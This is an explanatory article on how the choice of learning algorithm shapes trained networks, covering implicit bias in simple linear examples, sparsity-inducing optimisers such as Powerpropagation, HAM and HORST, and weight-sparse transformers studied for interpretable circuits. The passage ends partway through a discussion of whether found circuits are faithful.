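# Designing learning algorithms to give trained models chosen properties

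## The proposal, and why the training algorithm can matter

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with small random weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The result depends on the architecture (the form of the function, including how the weights combine with the input), the data, and the learning algorithm (the whole procedure that turns data into weights). Researchers routinely use architecture and data to give networks particular properties. For instance, they can build an image network that responds to an object in the same way wherever it is in the picture. But they have mostly judged learning algorithms by speed.

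In the position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that this habit leaves a useful tool unused. They propose that researchers deliberately design learning algorithms to produce networks with particular properties, such as having few active weights or forgetting less when they learn something new. Five of the paper's nine authors work at Google DeepMind.

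### How training works

Training needs a measure of failure. The loss is a single number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the right answers. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. The optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient into a step, and four optimisers come up again and again in this field:

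- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, multiplies it by a step size and subtracts the result from the weights.
- Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square. A weight with tiny gradients then moves about as far as a weight with large ones.
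- Shampoo treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and takes account of how the gradients of different weights vary together, so it rescales combinations of weights and not only single ones.
- Muon also works on whole matrices. It averages recent gradients into a matrix and then, before stepping, sets all of that matrix's singular values (its strengths along its main directions) to one.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, writes such update rules in a common form, in which the gradient is multiplied by a matrix, called the preconditioner, before each step. In SGD, the preconditioner leaves the gradient unchanged. In Adam, it is diagonal, so it scales the step for each weight separately. In matrix methods such as Shampoo, it also has off-diagonal entries, which make one weight's step depend on other weights' gradients.

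### One minimum or many

If the loss has a single lowest point, every optimiser that reaches it ends with the same weights, so the choice among them affects only how quickly training gets there.

Large networks usually have more weights than the training examples can determine, so many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well. These settings all have the same loss, so where training ends depends on the path it took. Inductive bias is whatever makes training end at one solution rather than another that fits equally well. The part of it that comes from the optimiser and isn't written into the loss is called implicit bias.

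Whether the choice of optimiser matters depends on whether the loss has a unique minimum. Pascanu and colleagues instead draw the line between convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, and the bumpy losses of neural networks. But a convex loss can also have a flat-bottomed trough with infinitely many lowest points, and the optimiser then affects which one training reaches. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied such troughs in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, because in linear models one can work out by hand where each algorithm stops.

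### A worked example with two weights

Take a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from an input (x₁, x₂). Give it one training example, the input (1, 2) with the target 2. The loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 2)², and it is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. (Zhao uses the same exercise with the target 1.)

Points on the line differ in size, which can be measured in several ways. The L1 norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The L2 norm is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the weights' squares. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any weight.

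In gradient descent, each update is a multiple of (1, 2), because the gradient here is the error times the input. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the weights go to (0.2, 0.4), then (0.3, 0.6), then (0.35, 0.7), and the error halves each time. The weights stay on the ray through (1, 2), which meets the line of perfect fits at (0.4, 0.8). Because the ray and the line meet at a right angle, this is the perfect fit nearest to zero, the one with the smallest L2 norm. Gunasekar and colleagues give the general result that, on such linear problems, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point in L2 distance, whatever the step size or batch size, as long as it converges.

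Sign descent uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient. Both weights need to rise, so they rise by the same amount and stay equal until they reach (2/3, 2/3). The steps have to shrink near the end, or the weights jump back and forth across the line. No perfect fit has a smaller L∞ norm, because w₁ + 2w₂ must equal 2 and can be at most three times the larger weight, so the larger weight must be at least 2/3. Adam also converges to (2/3, 2/3). Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that if some perfect fit has weights of equal magnitude, and each weight's sign matches the sign of its feature's correlation with the target, then Adam started from zero converges to that fit.

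The remaining rule multiplies each weight by exp(−step size × gradient entry) instead of adding something to it. A weight that started at zero would stay there, so both weights start at 0.0001. The gradient entry for w₂ is always twice the entry for w₁, so whenever w₁ has grown by some factor, w₂ has grown by the square of that factor. By the time the model fits, w₁ has grown about a hundredfold, to 0.01, and w₂ nearly ten-thousandfold, to 0.995. The resulting L1 norm is within half a percent of 1, the smallest on the line, which is reached at (0, 1).

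| Update rule | Final weights | L1 norm | L2 norm | L∞ norm | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.8) | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Sign descent | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Multiplicative, from 0.0001 | (0.01, 0.995) | 1.005 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.01 |

All three models are perfect on the training data. On the new input (1, 0), they predict 0.40, 0.67 and 0.01. Nothing in the model or the data favours one of these answers over the others, so the difference comes entirely from the learning algorithm.

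The starting point is part of that algorithm, and it strongly affects where the multiplicative rule ends. Started from 1 instead of 0.0001, the same rule ends at about (0.78, 0.61), which is not sparse. This happens because multiplicative updates are a case of mirror descent, a family of optimisers that measure distance in a way that depends on the current weights. Gunasekar and colleagues show that mirror descent ends at the perfect fit closest to the start by that measure. For the multiplicative rule with both weights starting at α, the distance is the sum over the weights of w ln(w/α) − w + α. Expanding this gives a term equal to ln(1/α) times the sum of the weights, which for positive weights is the L1 norm. At α = 0.0001, the factor ln(1/α) is about 9.2, large enough for the L1 term to dominate and favour sparse weights. At α = 1, the factor is zero and the L1 term disappears.

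### Does the pattern hold beyond the example?

In the table, each rule gives the smallest weights by its own norm, but this match is partly luck. Gradient descent and sign descent are both forms of steepest descent, which takes the best step of a fixed size. They differ in the norm that measures size (L2 for gradient descent, L∞ for sign descent). Gunasekar and colleagues found that steepest descent in a given norm does not always end at the perfect fit with the smallest such norm, which is an obstacle to designing an algorithm by picking a norm. Their counterexample has three weights, two training examples and a norm between L1 and L2. The end point changes with the step size, and even with infinitely small steps it is not the smallest-norm solution.

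The result of training is easier to predict for classification. With the usual classification losses, and data that a linear model can separate, the loss approaches zero without ever reaching it, so the weights keep growing and only their direction settles. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that, for linear models in this setting, steepest descent in any norm maximises the margin in the limit if the steps are small enough. The margin is the score of the least safely classified training example when the weights are scaled to size one in that norm.

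In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extend this to actual networks. They trained small networks with one hidden layer to classify 2,048 images of handwritten digits as even or odd, and compared the final margins. Gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, Adam and a sign-descent method reached the largest L∞ margins, and Muon reached the largest margin in a norm built from the singular values of the weight matrices. Their proof is narrower than the experiment. It applies to networks with smooth activation functions, requires a shrinking step size, assumes that the direction of the weights converges, and guarantees only that the final direction meets the local conditions for a largest margin. The experiment gave the same ranking for networks with the common ReLU activation, but ReLU is not smooth, and the proof applies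 to such networks only under an extra condition that the ones in the experiment seemed to violate.

The choice of optimiser measurably affects trained networks, at least small ones, but early results differed on whether the effect is good or bad. Wilson and colleagues built a dataset in which one feature equals the label, two features are constant, and every example also has a few features that appear nowhere else. Adam gives all of these features equal weight. On a new example, the unique features are useless and the two constant features outweigh the informative one, so the model labels every example positive and its error rate can come close to half. SGD makes no mistakes on the same data. *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018) reports the reverse on a different construction, where gradient descent put every new example in one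 class, while a variant of the adaptive method AdaGrad, and in most cases Adam too, found the right class. Neither result is strong evidence of which optimiser is better in general. An optimiser's bias helps when it suits the data, so a designer would need to know something about the task before choosing.

### What Pascanu and colleagues propose

Pascanu and colleagues attribute this neglect to the field's history. Sceptics once doubted that a method that uses only the local slope could find good weights for such a non-convex problem. But large enough networks, trained in the standard way, turned out to reach good weights reliably. Researchers then began to treat training as if it were nearly convex, and the natural way to improve training on a convex problem is to make it faster.

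The paper makes two arguments against this. One is that the optimiser can be an "effective and generic vehicle for various inductive biases". Each update divides the correction of an error among the weights, and over many updates this shapes how the network represents its inputs. Researchers already knew that optimisers affect accuracy on new data of the same kind. Pascanu and colleagues want to extend this idea to properties such as sparsity, the structure of representations and resistance to forgetting. They illustrate it with small networks that forget less when trained with Shampoo than with Adam, and with a known method for producing sparse weights that they recast as a preconditioner.

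Bigger networks often generalise better. One explanation is that they have so many minima that one is bound to lie near the small starting weights, where gradient descent will stop. Pascanu and colleagues observe that this benefit of size would then depend on gradient descent. An algorithm that took enormous steps would have no particular tendency to stop near the starting weights.

The other argument concerns what a network can learn at all. Theorists usually ask which functions an architecture can express, meaning those it computes under some setting of the weights. Pascanu and colleagues argue that what matters is the smaller set of functions that training can reach from its starting point, and that the optimiser helps determine this set. The two-weight model illustrates the difference. The weights (4, −1) fit the training example perfectly, since 4 − 2 = 2, so the architecture can express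 that solution. The multiplicative rule can never reach it from positive starting weights, because it multiplies each weight by a positive factor and so keeps it positive.

Pascanu and colleagues' own example is more ambitious, though they present it as something one could argue, not as a theorem. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time, using the same weights at each step. In theory such networks are Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation that a computer can. But to learn from something many steps back, gradient descent has to multiply together one factor for each step, and the product easily shrinks to almost nothing (0.9 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.00003). Some functions that the network can express may lie beyond regions where the gradient has almost vanished, so the networks that gradient descent can reach might not be Turing complete.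 If this is right, comparing architectures by what they can express, as people often do when debating transformers and recurrent networks, leaves out something important.

The proposal's core idea, choosing the result first and working back to the algorithm, has at least one clear precedent, although its authors believe their perspective is new. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida (2021) derive a formula for the predictions of a fully trained network of large but finite width. The learning algorithm affects these predictions only through six terms, which they call algorithm projectors. They therefore suggest "inverse algorithm design", in which one decides what form the projectors should have, then looks for a weight update rule that produces it. They expect the search to be difficult and do not attempt it.

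The formula also sets a limit on what such a design could do. Roberts and Yaida show that the projectors affect the part of the prediction that comes from learning new internal features, but not the part that comes from random differences between networks at the start. Their remark that a linear model's solution never depends on the details of the learning algorithm holds for gradient descent and its close relatives, but not for every algorithm. The two-weight model is linear, yet sign descent and the multiplicative rule each lead it to a different solution than gradient descent does.

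### Three claims to keep apart

The proposal contains three claims of very different strength, and evidence for one often gets taken as evidence for all of them.

The weakest claim is that the learning algorithm affects which solution training reaches. This has been proved for linear models. For networks, *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) and *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) both survey a large body of experiments showing that different optimisers, given the same objective, can reach solutions that differ in curvature and in accuracy on new data. It is still unclear how large these differences are in practice and whether they persist after careful tuning.

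A stronger claim is that people can choose a property in advance and design an algorithm that produces it. This is easy with two weights, where the multiplicative rule gives a sparse solution if the weights start close to zero. Theory is far from making this possible for real networks. In July 2026, Zhao still listed as an open question when AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, generalises better or worse than SGD. Gronich and Vardi end by asking in which settings an informed choice of optimiser could improve generalisation. Pascanu and colleagues describe their two examples as closer to thought experiments than to methods.

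Pascanu and colleagues ask for the optimiser to stand on a more equal footing with architecture, and suggest that some properties might be easier to get through the optimiser, especially when fine-tuning a large existing model whose architecture is already fixed. They do not make the stronger claim that designing the algorithm works better than changing the architecture or the data. In the two-weight model, if we add a second training example with input (1, 0) and target 0, only the weights (0, 1) fit both examples, so every optimiser that reaches zero loss ends there. Deleting w₁ from the model has the same effect, whereas the multiplicative rule could only approximate it. A specially designed algorithm has an advantage only where nobody has the extra example needed, or where the desired property, such as being slow to forget, is not a matter of giving the right output on any particular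 input.

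## Sparse weights through the update rule

A network is sparse if many of its weights are exactly zero. Zeros take little storage and some hardware can skip them, so sparsity can compress a large model. It may also make the model easier for people to interpret. The usual method is pruning, which means training the network, setting the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, and often training the remaining weights further. Deleting a small weight usually changes the network's outputs less than deleting a large one, though size is only a crude guide to importance.

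Pruning works best when most of the weights are already close to zero, and ordinary training does little to push them there. The optimisers in this section are designed to concentrate the weights' total size in fewer of them. They rarely make a weight exactly zero, so they make pruning easier but don't replace it.

### Powerpropagation

Schwarz, Jayakumar and colleagues (2021), in *Powerpropagation*, changed which variables training adjusts. They write each weight θ as a function of a new variable φ:

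θ = φ|φ|^(α−1), with α > 1

For positive φ this is φ^α, and the absolute value preserves the sign. The network can still compute everything it could before, but gradient descent now adjusts φ. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to φ is g multiplied by α|φ|^(α−1), which is tiny when φ is tiny. Large weights therefore adapt quickly and small ones barely move, a pattern that Schwarz and colleagues call "rich get richer". A weight at exactly zero never moves, so the common practice of starting a network's last layer at zero stops working.

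To test this, they trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and pruned it once with no further training. At some sparsity levels their method improved accuracy by up to 18%, and by up to 33% for a smaller network on the easier CIFAR-10 images. The gains were smaller with better pruning methods. When they gradually removed 95% of ResNet-50's weights during training, their method raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.1%, compared with 76.8% for the unpruned network. With Top-KAST, a stronger method that keeps the network sparse throughout training, the gains were between 0.06 and 0.34 percentage points.

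### The same bias as a preconditioner

Pascanu, who co-wrote the Powerpropagation paper, later returned to it as an example of optimiser design. Pascanu and colleagues observe that one could leave the model alone and instead multiply each weight's gradient by |θ|^β, for some β > 0. They say that this gives identical learning dynamics, but don't say which β matches which α. The chain rule gives the answer:

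1. A gradient step with step size η changes φ by −η · α|φ|^(α−1) · g.
2. A small change in φ changes θ by α|φ|^(α−1) times as much, so θ changes by about −η · α² · |φ|^(2(α−1)) · g.
3. Since |φ| = |θ|^(1/α), this equals −η · α² · |θ|^β · g, with β = 2(α−1)/α.

We can fold the constant α² into the step size. The factor α|φ|^(α−1) enters twice, once through the gradient and once through the conversion from φ back to θ. At α = 1, β is 0 and the update is ordinary gradient descent. At α = 2, β is 1, so a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. For small steps, the α = 2 update is the multiplicative rule from the two-weight example. At α = 3, the top of the range that Schwarz and colleagues recommend, β is 4/3 and the larger weight moves over 450 times as far as the smaller one.

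The match is only approximate for steps of finite size, so "identical" is too strong, though the two versions should behave alike if the steps are small. With α = 2 and a positive weight, one step on φ multiplies θ by (1 − 2ηg)², while the preconditioned step multiplies it by 1 − 4ηg. If ηg is 0.01, these factors are 0.9604 and 0.96. If ηg is 0.3, they are 0.16 and −0.2, so the step on φ shrinks the weight while the preconditioned step flips its sign.

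Adam also breaks the match. If training adjusts φ, every recent gradient contains the factor α|φ|^(α−1). This factor changes slowly, so Adam roughly cancels it when dividing by the gradient's recent size. Schwarz and colleagues avoid this by running Adam on the gradient for θ and multiplying its output by α|φ|^(α−1).

Pascanu and colleagues report that Powerpropagation loses much of its effect when Adam runs directly on φ. In the original paper's test on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits, however, plain Adam on φ did worse than the corrected version but still clearly better than a network without Powerpropagation. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that some benefit remains because Adam's running averages lag behind and so don't cancel the factor completely. The derivation above suggests another reason, which is that Adam can cancel the factor only where it appears in the gradient.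 The factor still appears in the conversion from φ to θ, so small weights still move less, though with half the original exponent.

Pascanu and colleagues prefer the preconditioner because it avoids computing powers of the weights in every forward pass and needs no special correction for Adam. They accept that training will be slower because they think a desirable property can justify slower training. They ran no new experiment on this version.

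They also argue that no standard penalty added to the loss could reproduce the exact effect. This is plausible for the path the weights take during training, but less clear for their final values. Many training runs include weight decay, which pulls the trained variables towards zero by penalising their squares. With α = 2, φ² equals |θ|, so weight decay on φ is an L1 penalty on the weights θ, a standard way to get sparsity. An experiment meant to show that the optimiser itself matters should therefore include a well-tuned L1 penalty as a baseline.

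### Why Adam works against sparsity

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are usually trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. *HORST* (Jacobs, Jain and Burkholz, 2026) argues that AdamW is one reason transformers are hard to prune. Adam behaves much like sign descent, which favours a small L∞ norm and so produced equal weights in the two-weight example. Sparsity instead requires a few large weights and many near zero.

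They demonstrate this with a linear classifier that has 100 input features, only two of which determine the label, and 80 training examples. Adam gave nearly all 100 features weights of about the same size. SGD gave the two informative features slightly larger weights than the rest. With multiplicative versions of both optimisers, the two informative weights stood out and the rest stayed near zero.

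They also find that the weights of an image transformer trained with AdamW are more spread out than those of a ResNet-50 trained with SGD. This is weaker evidence, because the two models differ in architecture as well as optimiser.

How strongly Adam evens out weights in practice is uncertain. The linear experiment used all the training examples at every step, whereas real training uses small batches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that, on random data, Adam approached the largest L∞ margin when it used the full dataset but came closer to the largest L2 margin when it used one example at a time. The paper also proves that the one-at-a-time version reaches the largest L2 margin for one structured family of datasets. *Watch Your Step* (2026) adds that Adam's bias depends on the learning-rate schedule. Neither result makes Adam favour sparse weights, but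 together they suggest that its tendency to even out weights holds only under particular conditions.

Steepest descent under the L1 norm favours sparsity, but it updates only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, which is impractical for a network with millions of weights. Mirror descent is a practical alternative that multiplies each gradient by a factor that depends on the current weight. For the hyperbolic entropy, a common choice, the factor is √(θ² + γ²), where γ is a constant. For weights much larger than γ, this is roughly |θ|, as in the multiplicative rule.

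Jacobs and colleagues find that each family of optimisers is practical for only one of the two biases:

| | Evens out weights (L∞) | Concentrates weights (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest descent | Sign descent: steps have a fixed maximum size, so training is stable | Coordinate descent: moves one weight per step, so it is too slow |
| Mirror descent | "Cosh" map: large weights almost stop moving | Hyperbolic entropy: favours sparsity, but a large gradient can cause a huge step |

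Most of the theory of mirror descent concerns linear models. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) extends it to a class of nonlinear networks that includes simple ReLU networks, in the limit of infinitely small steps. With the hyperbolic entropy, the weights approach a direction that meets the first-order conditions for maximizing the L1 margin. In networks with one hidden layer, this also leads to fewer active neurons.

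But getting there can take exponentially long. While the weights are much smaller than γ, the factor √(θ² + γ²) is close to γ for all of them, so the method behaves like ordinary gradient descent. The preference for sparsity appears only once the weights have grown. A smaller γ makes it appear sooner, but then weights near zero hardly move.

### HAM: an ordinary step, then an exponential step

A weight that hardly moves near zero also can't easily change sign, and under a purely multiplicative rule it can't change sign at all. Signs start out random, so many weights have to cross zero during training, and a sparse network has fewer other weights to compensate for the ones that don't. Earlier methods wrote each weight as a product of two trained numbers, which favours sparsity for the same reason that Powerpropagation does. But these methods double the number of variables, and weights get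 stuck at zero because weight decay steadily shrinks γ.

Jacobs, Gadhikar and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization*, address this with HAM, which alternates two steps:

1. Take an ordinary step with any optimiser, such as θ′ = θ − ηg.
2. Multiply the result by exp(−η(c · sign(θ′) · g + d)), using the same gradient g.

The constant c sets the strength of the bias towards sparsity, and d shrinks every weight a little, much like weight decay. HAM needs no second gradient and no extra memory.

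Suppose a weight starts at 0.05 but should be negative, and its gradient stays at 0.2, with η = 0.1, c = 10 and d = 0. In the first round, the ordinary step subtracts 0.02, giving 0.03, and the exponential step multiplies this by about 0.82, giving 0.025. After the second round the weight is 0.004. In the third, the ordinary step takes it across zero to −0.016. The gradient is now pushing the weight away from zero, so the exponential step increases its magnitude, giving −0.020. With the exponential step alone, the weight would be 0.027 after three rounds and would never cross zero. With the ordinary step alone, it would also cross zero in the third round, but would reach only −0.010.

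For very small steps, the two together multiply each gradient by 1 + c|θ|. This factor never falls below one, so small weights move as fast as in gradient descent, and large weights move faster. Powerpropagation, by contrast, slows small weights down. In both methods, the bias arises because large weights move faster relative to small ones. For linear regression that starts from zero, Jacobs and colleagues prove that HAM's bias changes from L2 to L1 as c grows from zero to infinity. A very large c would require a much smaller learning rate to keep training stable, so they recommend using HAM to aid a separate pruning method, not to produce sparsity by itself.

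They combined HAM with several pruning methods. The most accurate sparse networks came from AC/DC, which alternates between training all the weights and training only the largest, with the rest held at zero. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adding HAM to AC/DC raised accuracy from 74.75% to 76.66% at 90% sparsity, and from 72.59% to 75.45% at 95%. HAM also helped when they pruned their best densely trained models once. With 70% of the weights removed, the HAM model had an accuracy of 71.9%, compared with 37.8% for the standard model, but both were useless with 90% removed.

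It isn't clear how much of this comes from the implicit bias, because the main experiments used c and d together, and d is an explicit pull towards zero. In dense training of ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the data), c alone gave 76.72%, the same as the baseline, d alone gave 77.01%, and both together gave 77.51%. So the exponential step seems to help only when combined with shrinkage.

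HAM improved accuracy much less on transformers. On DeiT-small, an image transformer trained with AdamW, it raised accuracy from 72.5% to 73.2% at 50% sparsity.

### HORST: why the order matters

HORST is an attempt to get HAM's benefit in transformers. Jacobs and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch: HAM's ordinary step uses Adam's normalised update, while its exponential step still uses the raw gradient. HORST uses Adam's update in both. If a is that update, with the learning rate included, the second step becomes

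θ_new = θ′ × exp(−c · sign(θ′) · a − ηd)

The exponential step now acts on the output of Adam. To see why this order matters, suppose we replace Adam with sign descent and have two weights, 0.01 and 1, with gradients 0.3 and 0.5. If we multiply each gradient by the size of its weight, we get 0.003 and 0.5. Taking signs then turns both into 1, so both weights move equally. If we take signs first and then rescale, we get 0.01 and 1, so the small weight moves a hundredth as far as the large one. Taking the sign last removes the mirror map's rescaling because multiplying a number by something positive never changes its sign.

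In the classification problem with 100 features, applying the exponential map after Adam recovered a sparse solution close to the true one, while applying it before Adam led to overfitting much like plain Adam's.

Powerpropagation's correction for Adam already ran Adam on θ's gradient first and rescaled the update afterwards. For small steps and α = 2, it multiplies Adam's update by |θ|, as HORST's exponential step does. HORST differs in practice by also taking an ordinary step, which lets weights cross zero.

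Jacobs and colleagues prove that combining steepest descent in an Lp norm with the multiplicative map can favour sparsity. Their theorem covers a linear classifier trained on separable data with infinitely small steps, where p is any whole number from 2 upwards. The direction of the weights converges to one that meets the first-order conditions for the largest L1 margin. The mirror map therefore overrides the bias of the steepest-descent step for every such p.

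The theorem doesn't cover sign descent, which is the limit as p goes to infinity. Jacobs and colleagues say that the result suggests the same bias in that limit, but that proving it is an open problem. Sign descent is the most important case here because it is the usual stand-in for Adam. The theorem also doesn't cover HORST as people would run it, with an additional ordinary step, weight decay, small batches and a nonlinear network. The theorem is a good reason to try HORST, but evidence that it works on transformers has to come from experiments.

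### How much HORST helps

For the main test, Jacobs and colleagues trained two image transformers, DeiT-base and DeiT-small, on ImageNet for 300 epochs. They compared AdamW with HORST built on AdamW, and pruned with AC/DC in every run. The table gives accuracy on validation images.

| Model | Sparsity | AdamW | HORST | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-base | 70% | 76.15% | 78.89% | 2.7 |
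| DeiT-base | 80% | 74.18% | 78.63% | 4.5 |
| DeiT-base | 90% | 68.86% | 76.83% | 8.0 |
| DeiT-small | 70% | 71.59% | 78.42% | 6.8 |
| DeiT-small | 80% | 67.07% | 75.83% | 8.8 |
| DeiT-small | 90% | 59.64% | 69.41% | 9.8 |

These gains are well beyond the variation between runs (up to about 2.8 points either way). They also grow with sparsity, as one would expect if HORST makes pruning less harmful. Adam's update in the exponential step seems essential. In a single run of DeiT-small at 90% sparsity, HAM reached 60.1%, barely above AdamW's 59.2%, while HORST reached 70.5%. With longer training (600 epochs) at 70% sparsity, HORST still led by 5.2 points, again in a single run.

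However, some of the gain may be unrelated to sparsity. HORST reached 78.4% accuracy with 70% of the weights removed, while the HAM paper reports 72.3% for an unpruned DeiT-small trained with AdamW at the same learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of epochs. A sparse model shouldn't beat a well-trained dense one of the same kind by six points, so AdamW was probably performing poorly at these settings. Jacobs and colleagues used default settings for AdamW but chose HORST's c and d from several values. A fairer comparison would also tune AdamW's learning rate and weight decay, and report HORST's accuracy without pruning.

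Their language experiment comes closer to this. They trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million weights, on ordinary text without pruning. They then set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, with no further training. They left the embeddings and the first and last blocks intact, so "50%" in the next table means about 28% of all the model's weights were set to zero. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

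| Share of eligible weights removed | AdamW | HAM | HORST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.46 | 23.48 | 23.61 |
| 10% | 23.61 | 23.60 | 23.70 |
| 20% | 24.54 | 24.31 | 24.32 |
| 30% | 33.49 | 29.58 | 28.78 |
| 40% | 86.50 | 54.58 | 44.16 |
| 50% | 237.17 | 105.76 | 69.58 |

Before pruning, HORST performed slightly worse than AdamW, so its advantage after pruning can't come from better training in general. This is the clearest evidence in either paper that changing the update rule can produce a network that tolerates pruning better.

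The practical benefit is less impressive. At 20%, where the pruned models are still nearly as good as the originals, HORST improves on AdamW by only 0.2 and does no better than HAM. Its lead becomes large only where all three models have deteriorated badly. GPT-2 Small is also much smaller than current language models, which have billions of weights. People who compress such models can use more careful procedures, such as SparseGPT, which is designed to preserve each layer's behaviour as it removes weights. Jacobs and colleagues leave to future work whether HORST would add to the benefit of such a procedure or become unnecessary.

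## Sparse training to make a model readable

HORST and HAM leave many weights close to zero, and a separate pruning step then removes them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most weights to be exactly zero during training. They wanted a model that people can understand, and accepted that it would be much slower.

Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms a trained network runs by examining its weights and activations (the numbers its neurons produce on a given input). This is hard in ordinary "dense" language models, where each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of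 them. Spreading a concept out takes many connections, so if every neuron has only a few, training should tend to keep each concept in one place.

### How the constraint works

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. Each training step has two parts:

1. AdamW updates all the weights as usual.
2. Within each matrix, the procedure keeps a fixed number of weights with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero.

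Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, currently 0.50, 0.05, 0 and 0. If AdamW changes them to 0.49, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.01, the second part of the step keeps the two largest, 0.49 and 0.06, and sets the others to zero, so the third weight replaces the second. A weight can return from zero because AdamW still computes gradients and running averages for every weight. Training therefore determines which connections the model has, within the number the researchers set.

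All the weights can be nonzero at the start of training, and the number allowed to be nonzero usually falls steadily over the first half. For the largest and sparsest models, spreading the decline over the first 80% of training worked better. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. Gao and colleagues also allowed only about a quarter of activations to be nonzero at the points where layers exchange information.

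On a toy language task, they found that a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights gave a slightly higher loss than this hard limit at every level of sparsity.

### Isolating a circuit

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Each position in the list is a channel. Gao and colleagues define a node as a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes, and a circuit is a set of nodes and edges that carries out a task. For example, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

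The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must continue a variable name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data (mean ablation). They then kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the switches, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

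The circuits found this way passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity. The model still did the task with everything outside the circuit frozen, and freezing only the circuit ruined its performance.

For a given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Some of this difference comes from using the number of edges as the main measure of size, because nearly every possible connection between two nodes in a dense model has a nonzero weight and so counts as an edge. But Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes and mostly found the same pattern in smaller models trained on simple stories. All three sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks. On the third, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller.

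### Closing a quotation mark

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and studied each by hand for about a day. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It depends on an attention head, which copies information between tokens. The head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then copies information, called the "value", mostly from the tokens whose keys match best.

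1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is effectively constant, so the head picks out the opening mark, skips the text in between and copies the mark's type to the end of the string.
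3. The copied value is positive or negative, and this raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues take the low total as a sign that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### Counting brackets, and a failure predicted from the circuit

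In the bracket task, the model has to end a row with "]" if the list is flat and "]]" if it is nested. The circuit detects opening brackets, and an attention head then averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head applies a threshold to the average, and the model predicts "]]" if the average is high enough.

An average is a poor way to count. If a nested list has 2 opening brackets in 20 tokens, the average is 0.1, while a flat list of that length gives 0.05. But a nested list of 40 tokens also gives 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

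Gao and colleagues tried both, and the model failed as predicted. The long lists caused errors in the complete model and in dense models of similar ability, not just in the isolated circuit. This is better evidence than a small circuit diagram because the explanation correctly predicted behaviour on inputs that were not used to find it.

The bracket circuit is less tidy than the quotation circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the simplified description leaves out add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace for someone who didn't already know the task.

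### Does the circuit match what the model does?

Drori's main concern is that the search for switches can produce a circuit that the original model doesn't use. He demonstrated this with a nonsense task. The model had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", or with "when" if the name was a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, continuing with "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

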